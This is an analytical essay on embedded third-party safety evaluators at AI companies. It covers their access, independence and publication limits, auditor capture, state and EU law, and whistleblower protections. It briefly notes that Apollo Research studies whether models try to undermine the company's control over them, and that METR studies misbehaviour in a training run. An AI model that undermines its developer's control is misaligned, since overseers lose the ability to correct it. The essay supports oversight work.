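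A British House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for the full report, and Anthropic declined. On 4 December the committee's chair asked for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). A confidential copy would not help competitors unless somebody leaked it, so Anthropic's answer will show whether competition was its only reason for refusing.

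### OpenAI's terms

Altman promised in September that evaluators at OpenAI would have employee-like access too. OpenAI announced something narrower on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It signed up Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, is the most open about the conditions it works under. It says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. For six weeks from early December, its staff can study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, approves the individual staff members and sees the report before publication. Transluce takes no payment.

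Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models. OpenAI staff were worried about those models in November, so the public will learn least about the riskiest ones. But Transluce will give its complete findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release and otherwise hears mostly from managers. This may be the most useful clause in the agreement. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee.

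Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the company's control over them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms of the arrangement. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

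METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion.

None of these evaluators can stop a release, so the table rates only the other three properties:

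| Evaluator | Access | Independence | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Strong: similar to internal risk teams | Moderate: unpaid, but a guest of the company | Moderate: free to give its main conclusions, but not most of the key evidence |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Moderate: four months, selected models, approved staff | Moderate: has worked with OpenAI before | Moderate: can explain its limits |
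| METR at OpenAI | Moderate: deep, but on one training run | Moderate: sets its own priorities | Moderate: OpenAI can request redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Weak: six weeks, a handful of models | Moderate: unpaid, but OpenAI approves its staff | Weak: released models only |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Moderate: the internals of models in training | Weak: mainly serves OpenAI's researchers | Weak: shares lessons as the work goes on |

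OpenAI's terms include a waiting period before publication, and the company can request delays. A delay is sensible when a report describes a flaw that criminals could exploit. But OpenAI released two versions of Astra between September and November, and at that pace it could release another before Apollo's four months end.

Critics quoted in MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) object that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. A cautious start is defensible because outsiders with wide access are a security risk, but this one falls short of what Altman promised.

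### The bank-examiner comparison

Anthropic likens its evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. Karpf (2026) replies in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank examiners are there only because the government requires them, under threat of heavy fines, so a bank can't send them away.

Anthropic could probably expel METR. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Karpf and Gyges both wrote before Anthropic published its October terms, which bar it from vetoing METR's findings. But Amodei still describes the commitment to embedded evaluators as voluntary. METR's main protection is that expelling it would look very bad for Anthropic.

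Karpf draws a comparison with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from consulting for it, so it could have lost a lucrative client by auditing honestly.

The parallel fits METR poorly because METR takes no money from Anthropic. It fits the consulting firm Accenture better because Anthropic will pay Accenture to evaluate it. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic admits pooled or government funding would be better.

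Experimental evidence supports Anthropic's view on funding. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment, published in 2013, in which some factories instead got randomly assigned auditors who were paid from a central pool and subject to spot checks. Auditors chosen by the factories tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was really higher. The randomly assigned auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited went on to pollute less. The experiment can't show which change mattered most, and pollution is much easier to measure than the risk from an AI model.

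Karpf also worries about pay. He expects an evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the Anthropic employee at the next desk to apply for a job at Anthropic eventually. OpenAI's terms include cooling-off periods, which could help if they are long enough.

METR doesn't appear to have answered Karpf directly. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), published eight days after his article, is the closest to a reply. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but wrote in her own name. She argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can tell which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the company they are evaluating.

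Publishing the evidence is a good answer in principle, because readers who can check it don't need to trust the evaluator's motives. But it works only if the company allows it. Six weeks later METR published its report on Anthropic without most of the best evidence.

Cotra also thinks talk of auditing is premature. An accountant can check a company's accounts against settled rules, but AI companies' safety claims are often too vague to verify or disprove. She wants outsiders to investigate like scientists, looking for new evidence about risk. They could find something a committed founder hadn't thought to ask about, whereas an audit would mostly test claims the founder had chosen to make.

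### Whether evaluators come to share the company's commitment

In the experiments, successors who imagined their predecessor's feelings invested more in his failing project. An evaluator who eats lunch with a company's researchers for months has far more opportunity than those successors had to adopt the researchers' perspective.

Legal authority doesn't guarantee that examiners will be independent. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor, reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's supervision of banks before the financial crisis and found that its examiners had become too deferential to the banks. One employee told him that the "capture" of colleagues was visible within three weeks.

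METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre hosting some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. But METR criticised Anthropic's evidence in May even though it accepted the conclusion, which captured evaluators would have little reason to do. Nobody has measured whether the judgement of embedded evaluators shifts over time.

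A company can also get a lenient evaluator without corrupting anyone. Suppose five honest evaluators differ only by chance in how strict they are. If the company picks one at random, it has a 50% chance of getting one more lenient than is typical. If it picks the most lenient of the five, the chance is 97%. A founder who sincerely believes her models are safe would find that evaluator the most sensible of the five. Random assignment, as in Gujarat, would remove this effect.

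Evaluators can also have commitments. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some of them for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long warned about dangerous AI. Someone who has built a career on such warnings might interpret ambiguous evidence too pessimistically. Publishing the evidence would help expose bias in either direction.

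### What the law can compel

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, is the closest thing the United States has to a national policy. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The Accord is voluntary, which matters most at Meta and SpaceX, where nobody inside the company could stop the founder from breaking its commitments.

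State laws are binding, but they mostly require disclosure:

| Rule | Main requirements | Can it block a release? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White House Accord | Safety teams and outside auditors | No, and it is voluntary |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Published safety framework; incident reports within 15 days | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Published safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours | No |
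| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 | No |
| EU AI Act, enforceable against frontier developers since August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks; report serious incidents | Not in advance, but regulators can restrict or withdraw a model |

SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million against a large developer that breaks its own safety framework, which gives a voluntary stopping rule some legal force. But the developer may still rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The fine is also small relative to revenue. The law defines a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, and a company of that size takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours.

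The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's.

Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Auditors can tell the public that a company broke its rules, but an annual audit may come months after the release that broke them. The requirement also doesn't start until the beginning of 2028. If METR is right that Anthropic is moving at about twice its earlier speed, the company will by then have made progress that would have taken more than two years at the earlier speed.

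The European Union has the strongest powers. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a developer to withdraw a model from the European market, but only after the model has been released. The Act gives the Commission much less power over a model that a company trains and uses only in California.

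None of these laws requires a company to get an outsider's approval before training or releasing a model. In November Amodei proposed legislation that would make testing, auditing and embedded evaluators compulsory. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and that obeying the new rules would not protect a company from lawsuits. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. If governments adopted such rules, a company could no longer end the arrangement at will, which would remove much of Karpf's objection.

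### Employees who speak up

Employees usually see problems before outsiders do. In the Theranos case, the federal laboratory regulator had the power to act but needed an insider to tell it where to look. Erika Cheung wrote to the regulator in September 2015, shortly before its inspectors arrived.

AI companies have sometimes made it hard for former staff to speak out. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after Vox reported it, and Altman said he was embarrassed.

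California's SB 53 now forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the authorities or to managers who can investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and pass the reports to their directors at least every quarter, which gives the board some information that the founder hasn't filtered.

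The protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer on another team who discovers a problem may not be covered. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports illegal conduct, but releasing a dangerous model may be legal. EU whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

OpenAI's terms make embedded evaluators a poor outlet for worried staff. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says it has a process for confirming what assessors learn informally. Even so, an employee who is afraid of her managers is unlikely to start a conversation they will hear about.

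### What an outside veto would cost

An outsider who could block a release would have her own incentives. The public would blame her for approving a model that caused a disaster, but if she delayed a safe one, the people it would have helped would probably never find out. A regulator can therefore become too strict for the same reason that a founder becomes too lenient, because each bears only part of the consequences. Delay can also do direct harm. A model that finds software flaws helps defenders as well as attackers, and the flaws stay unfixed while it waits for approval.

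Expertise is scarce. METR spent about 27 person-weeks evaluating Anthropic, a company with thousands of employees. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has pointed out that evaluators use inconsistent methods, which makes their results hard to compare. She also warned that testing a model alone can miss the effect of surrounding software, which may let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. A veto based on a poor test could hold back the safer of two models.

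Evaluators would face more political pressure once they could stop a product worth billions of dollars. The attacks Curi described targeted people who can only publish reports. A government with a veto could use it against a company whose leaders had annoyed it, or approve a risky model to stay ahead of China. Governments can also become committed to a technology, as British ministers did with Concorde.
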